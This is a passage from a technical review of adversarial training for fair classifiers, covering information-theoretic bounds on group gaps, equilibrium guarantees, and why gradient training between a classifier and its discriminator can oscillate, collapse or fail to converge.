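Conversely, a small enough amount of information guarantees a small gap. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) shows that the information in a representation limits the group gap of any classifier built on it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) writes this limit as I ≥ ψ(gap), where ψ is a convex function that rises with the gap.

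An explicit version comes from Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, who proves that a normalised covariance between any bounded function of the output and any bounded function of the group is at most √(2I). For two equal groups, coding both the decision and the group as −1 or 1 turns this into

group gap ≤ √(2I)

With 0.046 nats, the limit is 0.304, barely above the actual gap of 0.30. Guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point requires mutual information below 0.00005 nats. Xu proves a similar limit for equalized odds, with I(Z;Ŷ|Y) in place of I(Z;Ŷ). Both limits need the true mutual information, but a trained discriminator gives only an underestimate.

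### Parity at every threshold

As noted earlier, a score that is independent of Z gives parity at every threshold t:

P(f(X) > t | Z=0) = P(f(X) > t | Z=1)

The converse is also true, because the shares above every threshold determine the distribution of scores. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls this strong demographic parity. This condition matters when the threshold may change after training, for example when a lender tightens its criteria.

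Parity at one threshold is much weaker than parity at every threshold, as *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) points out. Suppose half of group A scores 0.1 and the other half 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.4 and the other half 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, both groups have a positive rate of 50%. At 0.7, the rates are 0% and 50%. The gap in positive rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is 30 percentage points. A discriminator can identify everyone's group from the score, but the decision at 0.5 gives it no information about group.

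The same argument applies to equalized odds. If the score is independent of Z among people with the same true label, the groups' true and false positive rates match at every threshold.

The guarantee also covers representations. Kairouz and colleagues prove that if a representation is independent of Z, every classifier that uses only the representation satisfies demographic parity, even for a task nobody anticipated during training. They note that equalized odds has no such universal version, because its definition involves the label of a specific task.

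### When a classifier can be both optimal and fair

With the best discriminator in place, L_Z equals H(Z|f(X)), and the classifier's objective becomes

L_Y(θ) − λH(Z|f(X)) = L_Y(θ) + λI(Z;f(X)) − λH(Z)

The last term is a constant, so the classifier minimises its prediction loss plus λ times the information its score contains about the group.

Louppe and colleagues analyse the case λ = 1. L_Y is at least H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains when the features are known, and H(Z|f(X)) is at most H(Z). So the objective cannot fall below

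H(Y|X) − H(Z)

Their Proposition 1 states that if a minimax solution reaches this value, the classifier is both optimal and independent of Z. This is because the objective can equal the sum of the two limits only if both terms reach their limits, so L_Y must be as low as possible and the score must contain no information about Z. "Optimal" here means optimal given X but not Z.

The proposition applies only if a classifier reaches the limit, which is a demanding condition. Cross-entropy has a unique best score, P(Y=1|X), so there is only one optimal classifier, apart from different parameters that produce the same scores. The discriminator therefore has nothing to select from in this setting, although Louppe and colleagues describe it as a way to select an independent classifier from among the optimal ones. If P(Y=1|X) is already independent of Z, ordinary training would have found it. Otherwise,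 no classifier reaches the limit.

If the features include or determine the protected attribute, the average of P(Y=1|X) in each group is that group's base rate. If the base rates differ, no classifier can then be both optimal and independent of the attribute. If the features don't determine the attribute, such a classifier can exist despite different base rates, but only if the useful features carry no information about the group. No such classifier exists for Louppe and colleagues' own toy problem.

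Louppe and colleagues note that when the condition fails, several classifiers may all minimize the objective, some more accurate and others more independent.

The original GAN has no such conflict, because its generator has only one loss. Multiplying the generator's loss by 10 would change the size of its training steps but not the equilibrium. In fairness training, multiplying the discriminator's term by 10 changes which classifier is best.

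### The gap that remains at finite λ

None of the papers discussed here gives a formula for how close the ideal classifier gets to demographic parity, so we derive one below. The derivation applies when λ is large and the classifier gives each person one of two outputs.

Let ℓ(δ) be the lowest prediction loss of any classifier with a group gap of δ. Suppose that parity costs accuracy, so that allowing a small gap lowers the loss in proportion:

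ℓ(δ) ≈ ℓ(0) − aδ, with a > 0

The penalty for the gap is λ times the information, or about λδ²/(8p(1−p)). The classifier then minimises

ℓ(0) − aδ + λδ² / (8p(1−p))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

δ ≈ 4p(1−p)a / λ

The gap shrinks as λ grows, but no finite λ removes it. Near parity, a gap of size δ has a benefit proportional to δ and a penalty proportional to δ², so the benefit exceeds the penalty when δ is small enough.

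In the earlier group of 100 women and 100 men, 20 women and 40 men have high incomes. If the features determine everyone's income exactly and the classifier predicts a high income for 60 people in total, parity requires those 60 to be 30 women and 30 men. The classifier therefore has to label 10 low-earning women as high earners and 10 high-earning men as low earners.

Among the 60 positive predictions, 50 are right and 10 are wrong, odds of 5 to 1. Among the 140 negative predictions, the odds are 13 to 1. Each unit of gap corrects errors for a quarter of the population in each category, so the loss falls at the rate

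a = ¼(log 5 + log 13) ≈ 1.04 nats

With p = 0.3, the remaining gap is about 0.88/λ, which is slightly under 2 percentage points at λ = 50 and slightly under 1 at λ = 100. The approximation fails at λ = 1, where the perfect classifier, with its 20-point gap, has the lowest objective.

Constant-prediction collapse is an exception. If everyone gets the same output, p is 0 or 1 and the formula gives a gap of zero. This agrees with the earlier example, where a constant score was optimal once λ was large enough. So a finite λ can produce exact parity, but in the two-output case with a positive a, it does so only when the classifier gives everyone the same output.

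For equalized odds, Xu describes the best trade-off between the violation, I(Z;Ŷ|Y), and the information that predictions contain about the label, I(Y;Ŷ). If users may choose between classifiers at random, and the choice is visible, the curve of best trade-offs is concave. Each equal reduction in the violation then removes at least as much information about the label as the one before, so the last step towards exact fairness removes the most. Randomising between two ordinary classifiers can get arbitrarily close to any point on the curve.

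A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, so the criterion does not always conflict with accuracy. Xu gives two conditions under which it does: the features are independent of the group among people with the same label, and every label occurs in every group. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly then does no better than the best classifier that ignores the group, Z, so any improvement from using Z violates the criterion. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet the first condition.

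### A lower bound on errors under parity

The classifier's errors also have a minimum that no value of λ and no training procedure can change. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |difference in base rates|

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the two groups' error rates. This is the limit given earlier alongside Hardt and colleagues' objections to parity. If a gap remains, it reduces the required errors by the same amount:

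Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |difference in base rates| − group gap

In the example above, 10 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men receive wrong predictions. The two groups' error rates add up to 0.20, which equals the difference in base rates, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes. If all the errors occur in a group that makes up 1% of the population, a difference in base rates of 0.2 adds only 0.002 to the overall error rate. A fair classifier can therefore have high overall accuracy while making many wrong predictions for a small group.

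In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult dataset, the base rate is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.197, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers against a discriminator that took the last hidden layer as input, and varied the weight on the discriminator's loss. The last column below gives the bound for each measured gap.

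| Discriminator's weight | Sum of error rates | Group gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the bound explains little of the pattern. Incomes in this dataset are hard to predict, so even without a discriminator, the errors exceed 0.197, the minimum that exact parity would require. The bound therefore does not force any loss of accuracy here.

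The table also provides a rough check on the residual-gap formula. Between weights of 1 and 5, the gap falls by a factor of 3.5, not far from the predicted 5. Between 5 and 50, it should fall by a factor of 10, but it hardly changes while the errors rise sharply. The formula assumes a perfect discriminator and a classifier with two outputs, and this experiment has neither. A limited discriminator or incomplete training could explain the remaining gap, but we can't tell which from the table.

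Zhao and Gordon also prove a much weaker version of the bound in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the discriminator estimates. For Adult, this version only requires the error rates to add up to at least about 0.02, even if the two groups' representations are identical.

They also show that identical representations can help equalise the groups' error rates if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is similar in both groups. In their experiment, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 without a discriminator to 0.112 at the highest weight.

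Since classifiers train on cross-entropy, a bound on that loss is more directly relevant. According to *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020), any fair classifier has a cross-entropy loss of at least

|difference in base rates| × H(Z)

even if the features determine the label perfectly. For the 200 people this is 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.139 nats. A classifier with three scores can achieve it. It gives a score of 1 to 20 high-earning women and 20 high-earning men, a score of 0.5 to 20 low-earning women and the other 20 high-earning men, and a score of 0 to everyone else. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, and the only loss comes from the 40 people with a score of 0.5. For Adult, the minimum is about 0.125 nats.

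### Zhang and colleagues' guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a seemingly stronger result. They conclude that the classifier satisfies the chosen fairness criterion exactly if training converges and certain other conditions hold. Their argument has two parts.

Proposition 1 concerns the end point of training, (θ*, φ*). It assumes that L_Z is convex in the discriminator's parameters φ, concave (dome-shaped) in the classifier's parameters θ, and smooth. It also assumes that some parameters θ₀ give everyone the same output, and that some parameters φ₀ make the discriminator ignore the output and guess as well as it can without it. If training converges, then

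L_Z(θ*,φ*) = L_Z(θ*,φ₀)

so the discriminator gains nothing from the classifier's output. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

L_Z(θ*,φ₀) ≥ L_Z(θ*,φ*) ≥ L_Z(θ₀,φ*) ≥ L_Z(θ₀,φ₀) = L_Z(θ*,φ₀)

The first step holds because φ* is the discriminator's best response to θ*. The second holds because θ* maximizes L_Z against φ*. The third holds because no discriminator beats φ₀ when the classifier's output is constant. The final equality holds because φ₀ ignores the output. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every quantity in it is equal.

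Propositions 2 and 3 connect this to fairness. If an optimal discriminator's loss is H(Z), then Ŷ must be independent of Z, because any dependence would make H(Z|Ŷ) lower than H(Z) and the discriminator could achieve a lower loss. With the true label Y as an extra input and H(Z|Y) in place of H(Z), the same argument gives equalized odds. Neither proposition assumes convexity; both restate the fact that mutual information is zero only under independence.

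The full guarantee needs both parts, so the discriminator must be strong enough to find any dependence, and its loss must be convex in φ. Logistic regression meets both requirements for a yes-or-no output, but it may miss some patterns in a continuous score. A neural network can find more of them, but its loss is not convex. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks do not satisfy their assumptions, but argue that proofs of this kind need some such assumption.

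Concavity in θ fails even for very simple models. Suppose the classifier is linear, with log-odds w·x, and a logistic discriminator receives the log-odds. With the discriminator fixed, L_Z is convex in w, but Proposition 1 requires it to be concave. A convex function that is not constant has no upper bound, so the classifier can keep raising L_Z by making its scores increasingly misleading. It therefore has no best response to that discriminator.

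### Where the projection term allows training to stop

The projection term explains the apparent contradiction between exact fairness in Proposition 1 and the residual-gap formula. The second inequality in the chain requires h, the gradient of L_Z with respect to θ, to be zero at the end point. An update without this term stops where g = λh, where g is the gradient of L_Y, so h need not be zero and the discriminator can keep an advantage.

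Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, analyse the difference between the two updates. With a small step size η, an ordinary step changes L_Z by about

η(λ‖h‖² − g·h)

This change is negative when g·h is greater than λ‖h‖², and the step then helps the discriminator. Their example is a dataset in which most members of one group have the same label, so accuracy conflicts strongly with parity. With the projection term, the change is about ηλ‖h‖² whatever g is, and is never negative.

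The next step is another new derivation, and it proves the earlier statement about where the projected update stops. Let g⊥ = g − proj_h g be the part of g perpendicular to h. The update direction is g⊥ − λh, and by Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is

‖g⊥‖² + λ²‖h‖²

With a constant step size and a constant λ above zero, the classifier stops changing only if both terms of its update are zero. The second term is zero only if h = 0. The projection term is then zero too, so g⊥ = g, and the first term is zero only if g = 0. A fixed point must therefore be stationary for both accuracy and fairness.

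If accuracy falls at a first-order rate a as the classifier approaches parity, then moving away from parity lowers L_Y, so g is not zero at parity and parity is not a fixed point. Proposition 1 assumes that training converges, but when accuracy and fairness conflict, there may be no point for it to converge to. The guarantee is therefore safest when Louppe and colleagues' condition holds, and in that case a discriminator is hardly needed.

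Training can still get close to a fair classifier without a fixed point. If the classifier has a single parameter, g always lies along h, so the projection removes all of g, and the classifier approaches the point where h = 0 even though g is not zero there. With many parameters, the part of g that remains after the projection can keep pushing the classifier off such a point, so it moves around nearby. Smaller steps reduce this movement. In practice, Zhang and colleagues shrank the step size in proportion to 1/t at step t and raised λ in proportion to √t.

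Celis and Keswani prove convergence for the projected update. In their theorem, λ shrinks as t^(−c) with c below ½, and with c = ¼ the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best fairness value grows as 1/ε². But they assume that the norms of g and h stay within a constant factor of each other, so one gradient can be zero only if the other is. If the prediction loss is convex, this assumption and the theorem's concavity assumption together imply that the fairest classifier is also the most accurate. Their analysis also updates the classifier's and the discriminator's parameters by gradient ascent on the same function, so it does not cover a discriminator that works against the classifier.

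## Theory: why gradient training can miss the equilibrium

The equilibrium results describe where an ideal classifier and a perfect discriminator would end up, but leave open whether training gets there. *FairITR*, for example, proves that decisions are independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum of its game, but makes no claim about how gradient steps would reach it. Zhang and colleagues, whose guarantees assume convergence, call guaranteed convergence "harder to achieve, both in theory and practice".

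Ordinary training reduces one fixed loss function, but in adversarial training each network's updates change the other network's loss. According to the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), alternating gradient steps in games between neural networks can cycle or converge to points that are not guaranteed to be equilibria.

### How the two networks chase each other

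Suppose men have higher scores than women on average. The discriminator learns to predict "man" from a high score, and the classifier responds by lowering men's scores and raising women's. Once the averages match, this prediction is useless, but the discriminator keeps making it for a while because its parameters change only a little at each step. The classifier keeps adjusting to the outdated prediction, so women's average score rises above men's. The discriminator then learns to predict "woman" from a high score, and the classifier reverses direction.

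Just after the classifier overshoots, the discriminator does worse than chance. The discriminator's loss is high, but the classifier's scores are not fair, because reversing the discriminator's guesses would give better-than-chance accuracy.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, point out a related weakness in the usual objective. If there are three groups and a person belongs to group 1, the discriminator outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same loss, although only the second is uninformative. They therefore train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the discriminator's output, so that the encoder gains nothing by making the discriminator confidently wrong. The drawback is that if the discriminator's input is a single score and it is undecided at only one value of that score, its entropy is highest when everyone gets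 that value.

### A two-variable model

A model with two numbers is enough to show when the chase settles down. Let w be the gap between the groups' average scores, and let w₀ be the gap that the most accurate classifier would have. Let u be the slope of the discriminator's guess, which is positive if it guesses "man" for high scores. With step size η, both numbers change at once:

w ← w − η(c(w − w₀) + λu)

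u ← u + η(w − ku)

These updates are gradient steps on a prediction loss of c(w − w₀)²/2 and a discriminator gain of uw − ku²/2. The term c(w − w₀) comes from the prediction loss and pulls towards the accurate classifier, while λu is the push from the discriminator. The gap drives the growth of the slope u, and the term ku limits that growth.

The gain approximates the cross-entropy used in practice. Cross-entropy reduces to this formula with k = 1 when the two groups are the same size, the output is yes-or-no and positive half the time, and the gap is small. Here u is a quarter of the slope in log-odds.

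Set c = k = 1. Neither number changes when u = w and w − w₀ + λu = 0, which gives

w = u = w₀/(1 + λ)

This is the model's version of the residual gap. To see whether training reaches it, let x and y be the distances of w and u from these values. One step turns them into

x′ = (1 − η)x − ηλy

y′ = ηx + (1 − η)y

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel, and

x′² + λy′² = [(1 − η)² + λη²] (x² + λy²)

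So the distance shrinks at every step if the bracket is below 1, which for λ above zero means

η < 2/(1 + λ)

With λ = 4 and a starting gap of 20 percentage points, as in the earlier data where 20% of women and 40% of men have high incomes, the resting gap is 4 points and η must be below 0.4. Here is the path for η = 0.2, starting with a discriminator that has learned nothing.

| Step | Gap w | Slope u |
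|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| 6 | −0.022 | 0.074 |
| 8 | −0.033 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 13 | 0.072 | 0.026 |

At step 6, women already have the higher average score, but the discriminator still predicts "man" for high scores. The swings shrink by about 11% per step and reach 1% of their original size after 41 steps.

With λ = 99, the resting gap is only 0.2 points, but the step size η must be below 0.02 for the swings to die out. Even at η = 0.01, the value that damps the swings fastest, the gap reaches almost 17 points in women's favour after about 32 steps. The discriminator then reverses its guess, and the swings take more than 900 steps to fall to 1%. A step size of 0.1, which is safe for λ = 4, makes the swings grow by 34% per step.

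Without damping (c = k = 0) and with λ = 1, the only resting point is w = u = 0, and each step multiplies w² + u² by 1 + η². Training therefore spirals outward for every positive η. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. At η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 139 steps.

For general c and k, the limit on η is (c + k)/(ck + λ) whenever the system oscillates. The supervised loss and the discriminator's penalty for overconfidence therefore both damp the oscillation in this model. A larger λ reduces the remaining gap but also lowers the largest stable step.

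The same calculation suggests that Zhang and colleagues' projection term reduces damping. With a single classifier parameter, the projection has the same effect as setting c = 0 whenever u is not zero, which lowers the limit at λ = 99 from 0.02 to about 0.01. A network with many parameters loses only part of its prediction gradient, but the lost damping could help explain why Roh and colleagues found training less stable with the term.

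### Alternating steps and prediction steps

Simultaneous updates, as in gradient reversal, are the harder case. Suppose instead that the classifier moves first and the discriminator then responds to the new gap. With c = k = 1, the limit becomes

η < 2/(1 + √λ)

| λ | Resting gap if w₀ = 0.20 | Limit on η, simultaneous | Limit on η, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
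| 99 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

At λ = 99 and η = 0.1, where simultaneous training diverges, the swings under alternating training shrink by about 10% per step. Training the discriminator to completion before each classifier step prevents swings caused by the discriminator's lag, because the slope always matches the current gap. But the discriminator then adjusts to the whole gap at once, so the limit on η is again 2/(1 + λ).

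Alternating the players' updates is not enough to make the undamped game converge. In *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets with Prediction Methods*, Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2017) analysed games whose objective is a product of the two players' parameters, as it is here when c = k = 0. They showed that, for small steps, alternating updates circle the equilibrium without approaching it, like the motion of a frictionless spring.

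Yadav and colleagues' remedy is to extrapolate the classifier's last move. After the classifier moves from w to w′, the discriminator trains against w′ + (w′ − w), the position the classifier would reach by repeating that move. In the undamped model, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about √(1 − η²) per step, so training spirals inward. They also proved convergence with noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink as 1/√t. The theorem requires an objective convex for one player and concave for the other, and it applies to the average of the parameters over training.

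*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019) reports that work on GANs has also found that simultaneous gradient descent fails to converge without extra regularisation terms. Whether a fair classifier's prediction loss can provide enough damping in place of these terms depends on λ, the step size, and the shape of the loss near the equilibrium.

Many implementations also change λ during training. The usual schedule in domain adaptation raises it gradually from 0 to 1, which keeps the noisy early discriminator from disturbing the classifier. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) warns that gradient reversal is sensitive to this schedule and to the relative capacities of the networks. In the two-variable model, a step size that is stable early on can become unstable as λ rises, which may partly explain the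 sensitivity to the schedule. With η = 0.3, for example, simultaneous training becomes unstable once λ passes 5.7.

### Local equilibria in domain-adversarial training

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem for full neural networks in *Domain Adversarial Training A Game Perspective*. Their game has three players: a network that extracts features, a classifier that predicts labels from them, and a discriminator that predicts which dataset an example came from. They define success as a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its loss by slightly changing its own parameters.

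Splitting the classifier into two players can change which points are equilibria. In an example from Acuna and colleagues, two cooperating players choose ω₁ and ω₂ to minimise ½(ω₁² + 4ω₁ω₂ + ω₂²). At (0, 0) neither player can lower the loss alone, but together they can lower it from 0 to −1 by moving to (−1, 1). Acuna and colleagues avoid such cases by restricting their convergence analysis to strict local equilibria, which satisfy a stronger condition on the second derivatives.

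Near such an equilibrium, infinitely small gradient steps converge. Real steps have a finite size, and the error this introduces pushes training outward. To measure the effect, Acuna and colleagues linearise the updates around the equilibrium and compute the eigenvalues a + ib of the resulting matrix. The real part a is negative and describes how fast the system settles, and the imaginary part b describes how fast it rotates. When b is larger than a in absolute value, their limit on the step size is

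η < −2a/(b² − a²)

Fast rotation with weak damping therefore requires very small steps. For the two-variable model with c = k = 1, a is −1 and b is √λ, so the formula gives a limit of 2/(λ − 1), while the exact limit is 2/(1 + λ). Because the formula is an approximation for small steps, it is close at λ = 99 (0.0204 compared with 0.02) but much too high at λ = 4 (0.67 compared with 0.4). The paper's worked example also mistakenly gives a limit of 0.0062, ten times the value its formula produces.

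Acuna and colleagues propose replacing gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which are standard for solving differential equations. The simplest method takes a trial step, computes the gradient again, and then moves along the average of the two gradients. In their analysis the limit on η disappears, but that result also relies on an approximation. In the two-variable model with λ = 99, the exact limit for the simplest method is about 0.105, five times the limit for plain simultaneous steps, but each step requires two gradient computations.

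The theory assumes that training starts near a strict local equilibrium. Acuna and colleagues admit that this may not hold in practice and is hard to verify. The theory also assumes that gradients are computed on the whole dataset, without the noise of small batches.

### Vanishing and misleading gradients

In fairness training, gradients vanish when the discriminator is nearly certain of everyone's group. If the discriminator gives probability D to a person's actual group, the classifier's fairness term changes at a rate of λ(1 − D) per unit of its log-odds. This rate is 0.4λ when D is 0.6 and 0.01λ when D is 0.99.

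The discriminator can be this certain only if the groups barely overlap in its input. A one-dimensional score is unlikely to separate them so well, because most useful classifiers give many high and low scores in both groups. In the earlier table of 200 people, even the best discriminator guesses the group correctly from the prediction for only 59.5% of people. Internal representations can contain much more information about the group, as in Parikh and colleagues' experiment. Vanishing gradients are therefore a greater danger for methods like Edwards and Storkey's, which apply the discriminator to a representation.

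Edwards and Storkey say the key issue in training is keeping the networks balanced. If the discriminator is too competent, its gradients are weak, and if it is too incompetent, they are uninformative. They tried pausing the discriminator when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the other networks when it fell below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes improved results. However, the lower threshold could be much too high for a discriminator that takes a score as input. On the table of 200 people, the best discriminator never reaches 60% accuracy, so the classifier would never train, despite a gap of 19 points between the groups.

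*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) describes the problem as a paradox. When the discriminator is incompetent, its high loss tends to produce large gradients, so the encoder takes a big step in a direction that means little. As the discriminator becomes competent, the direction becomes useful, but the gradients tend to be small and so is the encoder's step. Extra discriminator training can make the gradients too small, while strictly alternating encoder and discriminator updates may leave a large discriminator permanently undertrained.

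This description fits some incompetent discriminators better than others. A discriminator that ignores its input has zero slope, so it does not push the classifier. The harmful kind has a steep slope left over from earlier in training, as at step 6 in the path above.

With cross-entropy losses, the classifier may have no best response if the discriminator's slope is steep. Suppose the discriminator's log-odds change by u for each unit of the classifier's log-odds. As the classifier pushes a person's score far in the wrong direction, its prediction loss grows in proportion to the log-odds, and its reward for misleading the discriminator grows up to λ|u| times as fast. If λ|u| exceeds 1, a flexible classifier can lower its objective without limit by sending scores to 0 or 1 regardless of the labels. Yadav and colleagues note that adversarial training in general has this problem because the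 loss may have no lower bound, so if one player's steps are too powerful, training diverges and the network collapses.

### Constant-prediction collapse

The classifier's counterpart of mode collapse is to give everyone the same score, and only the prediction loss opposes it.

An imperfect discriminator can encourage collapse by rewarding the classifier for moving its scores closer together. If the classifier in the earlier example changes its scores from 0.69 and 0.11 to 0.301 and 0.299, they still contain exactly as much information about the group, and a perfect discriminator's loss stays at 0.97 bits. A discriminator with a limited slope, or one that has not trained long enough to become steep, can hardly distinguish the new scores, so its loss rises towards 1 bit. The classifier's prediction loss also rises, from 0.63 bits to about 0.88, almost the same as for a constant score.

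At the usual threshold of 0.5, the squeezed classifier predicts a low income for everyone. A user who moves the threshold to 0.3 gets back the original decisions and their 19-point gap. A classifier that appears to have collapsed can therefore still have unfair scores.

Against a perfect discriminator, a classifier would gain nothing by squeezing its scores closer together until they became identical. But if the scores did collapse to a constant, that state would be hard to escape. A tiny difference in scores that correlates with the group would improve the predictions only slightly, while the discriminator would detect it in full.

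Celis and Keswani changed the labels in the Adult dataset to strengthen the correlation between income and sex. On the three resulting datasets with the highest correlations, an implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method predicted a low income for everyone. This may not have been a failure of training, because a fair classifier can predict little about a label that sex nearly determines, and a constant prediction may be close to the best solution for the chosen λ.

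Their own classifier has an extra input that is either random noise or a constant. The weight on this input grew as the correlation increased, which pushes the predictions towards randomness or a constant. Random scores would satisfy parity just as identical scores do, so a classifier can be useless even if its scores vary.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

Gradient training may fail to reach an equilibrium because none exists. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, show that existence depends on what the generator can represent. A generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly forms an equilibrium with a discriminator that gives every sample the same output. If the generator can't reproduce the distribution exactly, there may be no equilibrium.

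One counterexample uses data from a normal distribution with variance above 1, and a linear generator whose samples can have a variance of at most 1. Real samples are more spread out, so the best discriminator treats points far from the centre as real. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator can improve by shifting all its samples outward, even though this makes them less like the data. The discriminator then changes its rule, and no pair of strategies is stable. However, when the data are less spread out than the generator's samples, some types of GAN with a limited generator do have an equilibrium.

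Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether trained GANs had reached an equilibrium. They trained three standard designs on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then froze each discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps. If the networks had been at an equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen. In all six cases it fell quickly, and the images lost their quality. So a GAN can produce good images at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, as long as both networks keep training.

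Their positive result requires the distributions to match exactly. A classifier can meet this condition more easily, because a constant score gives both groups the same distribution. But their proof does not carry over to classifiers, because the best response to a discriminator that ignores the score is to maximise accuracy, which usually breaks parity. A classifier paired with such a discriminator is in equilibrium only if the most accurate classifier is already fair, which is also Louppe and colleagues' condition. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) calls this a "win-win" equilibrium and notes that, for networks of unlimited capacity, it does not depend on the fairness weight. If the most accurate classifier is unfair, the result is a "competing" equilibrium, in which removing information about the attribute harms the predictions.

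The game between an idealised fair classifier and its discriminator has an equilibrium even when accuracy and fairness conflict. In this idealised case, the population is finite, and the classifier chooses, for each kind of person, a probability for every score on a fixed finite list. The objective is linear in these probabilities when the discriminator is fixed, and concave in the discriminator's probabilities when the classifier is fixed, because the logarithm is concave. Sion's minimax theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's result for zero-sum games, then guarantees an equilibrium, though it need not satisfy parity.

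Real classifiers rarely fit these assumptions. They usually give each person a single score, their networks can represent only some scoring rules, and the objective is not convex in θ. A Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the classifier commits first and the discriminator then responds as well as it can, is an easier condition to meet. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that such equilibria exist for GANs under mild continuity assumptions. During training, however, a classifier at a Stackelberg equilibrium may still be able to improve against a discriminator that reacts too slowly.

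Farnia and Ozdaglar's proximal equilibrium lies between the two. It lets the discriminator adjust in response to the classifier, but makes large adjustments costly.

### Celis and Keswani's analysis of the plain update

Celis and Keswani argue that an update without the projection term can fail even when there is no discriminator to train. Their counterexample uses the dataset described earlier, in which accuracy and parity conflict, and replaces the discriminator with a fixed penalty on the gap between the groups. They conclude that the fairness measure gets worse at every step and that training never achieves parity.

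In the two-variable model, suppose the prediction loss is (w − w₀)²/2 and the classifier maximises a fairness function of −w²/2. The plain update increases the gap if it is below w₀/(1 + λ) and reduces it if it is above, so the fairness measure gets worse only until the gap reaches that value. With a constant λ, the counterexample shows that a gap remains, but not that fairness deteriorates forever. If λ shrinks over time, as it does in Celis and Keswani's algorithm, the gap at which the plain update settles moves back towards w₀.

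The counterexample in the 2019 preprint defines the fairness function as the squared gap and has the classifier maximise it, which would make the classifier less fair, so the function needs a minus sign. The main model has a different problem. Its fairness function is the negative of the discriminator's loss, minus a penalty for the gap, and both players maximise it. The first term therefore rewards the classifier for making the group easier to predict, and only the penalty pushes towards parity.

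This is also why their convergence theorem does not cover a discriminator that works against the classifier. In the theorem, both players maximize the same function, which is assumed to be concave in their parameters together. With suitable step sizes, every step increases this function, so the proof can bound how quickly training approaches the maximum. Such a bound is harder to prove for a minimax game, because one player's step can undo the other's.

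Celis and Keswani also analyse an accelerated version of their algorithm. Their bound on its distance from the best fairness value contains a term that does not shrink with the number of steps, so the bound would not guarantee parity however long training ran.

### Convergence proofs from 2025

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that training can reach a global equilibrium between two neural networks, and describe this as the first such result for two-layer networks. Their proof relies on "hidden" convexity, meaning that the loss is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, although this does not hold for the networks' parameters.

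Both networks start with random parameters and train with alternating gradient steps. If the networks are wide enough, small changes in the parameters can move the outputs in any direction, so a network far from its optimum always has a substantial gradient. This property could fail as the parameters change, so the main part of the proof bounds the total distance they move during training and shows that they stay in the region where the property holds. The distance to equilibrium then shrinks exponentially.

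The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input features. Edwards and Storkey trained on 35,000 rows of the Adult dataset with 102 features, for which the formula gives about 400 billion hidden neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists and that the loss has the form

I₁(F) + I₂(F,G) − I₃(G)

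where F and G are the networks' outputs, I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex, and I₂ is linear in each output separately. The two-variable model has this form once the discriminator's step size absorbs the factor λ. A neural discriminator on a classifier's score generally does not, because it takes the classifier's output as its input, and its loss depends on that output in a nonlinear way. The result makes it more plausible that large networks can find equilibria, but it does not cover adversarial fairness training.

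*FAST-CAD* (Sha, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient reversal to make a stroke-diagnosis system work equally well across age, sex and posture, and states that training converges to an equilibrium where the groups are indistinguishable. Its listed assumptions are smooth and bounded losses, bounded gradients, limited noise and suitable step sizes. These assumptions don't rule out cycling, and the proof doesn't show that the equilibrium attracts nearby points.

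The proof also makes the discriminator learn more slowly than the encoder, so the encoder adapts fully to a discriminator that hardly moves. This reverses the order in the equilibrium analysis, where the discriminator responds to each classifier. The signs are also inconsistent, because the discriminator maximises its own cross-entropy loss in the stated objective but minimises it in the next step of the argument.

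## First experiments: results from the authors of the methods

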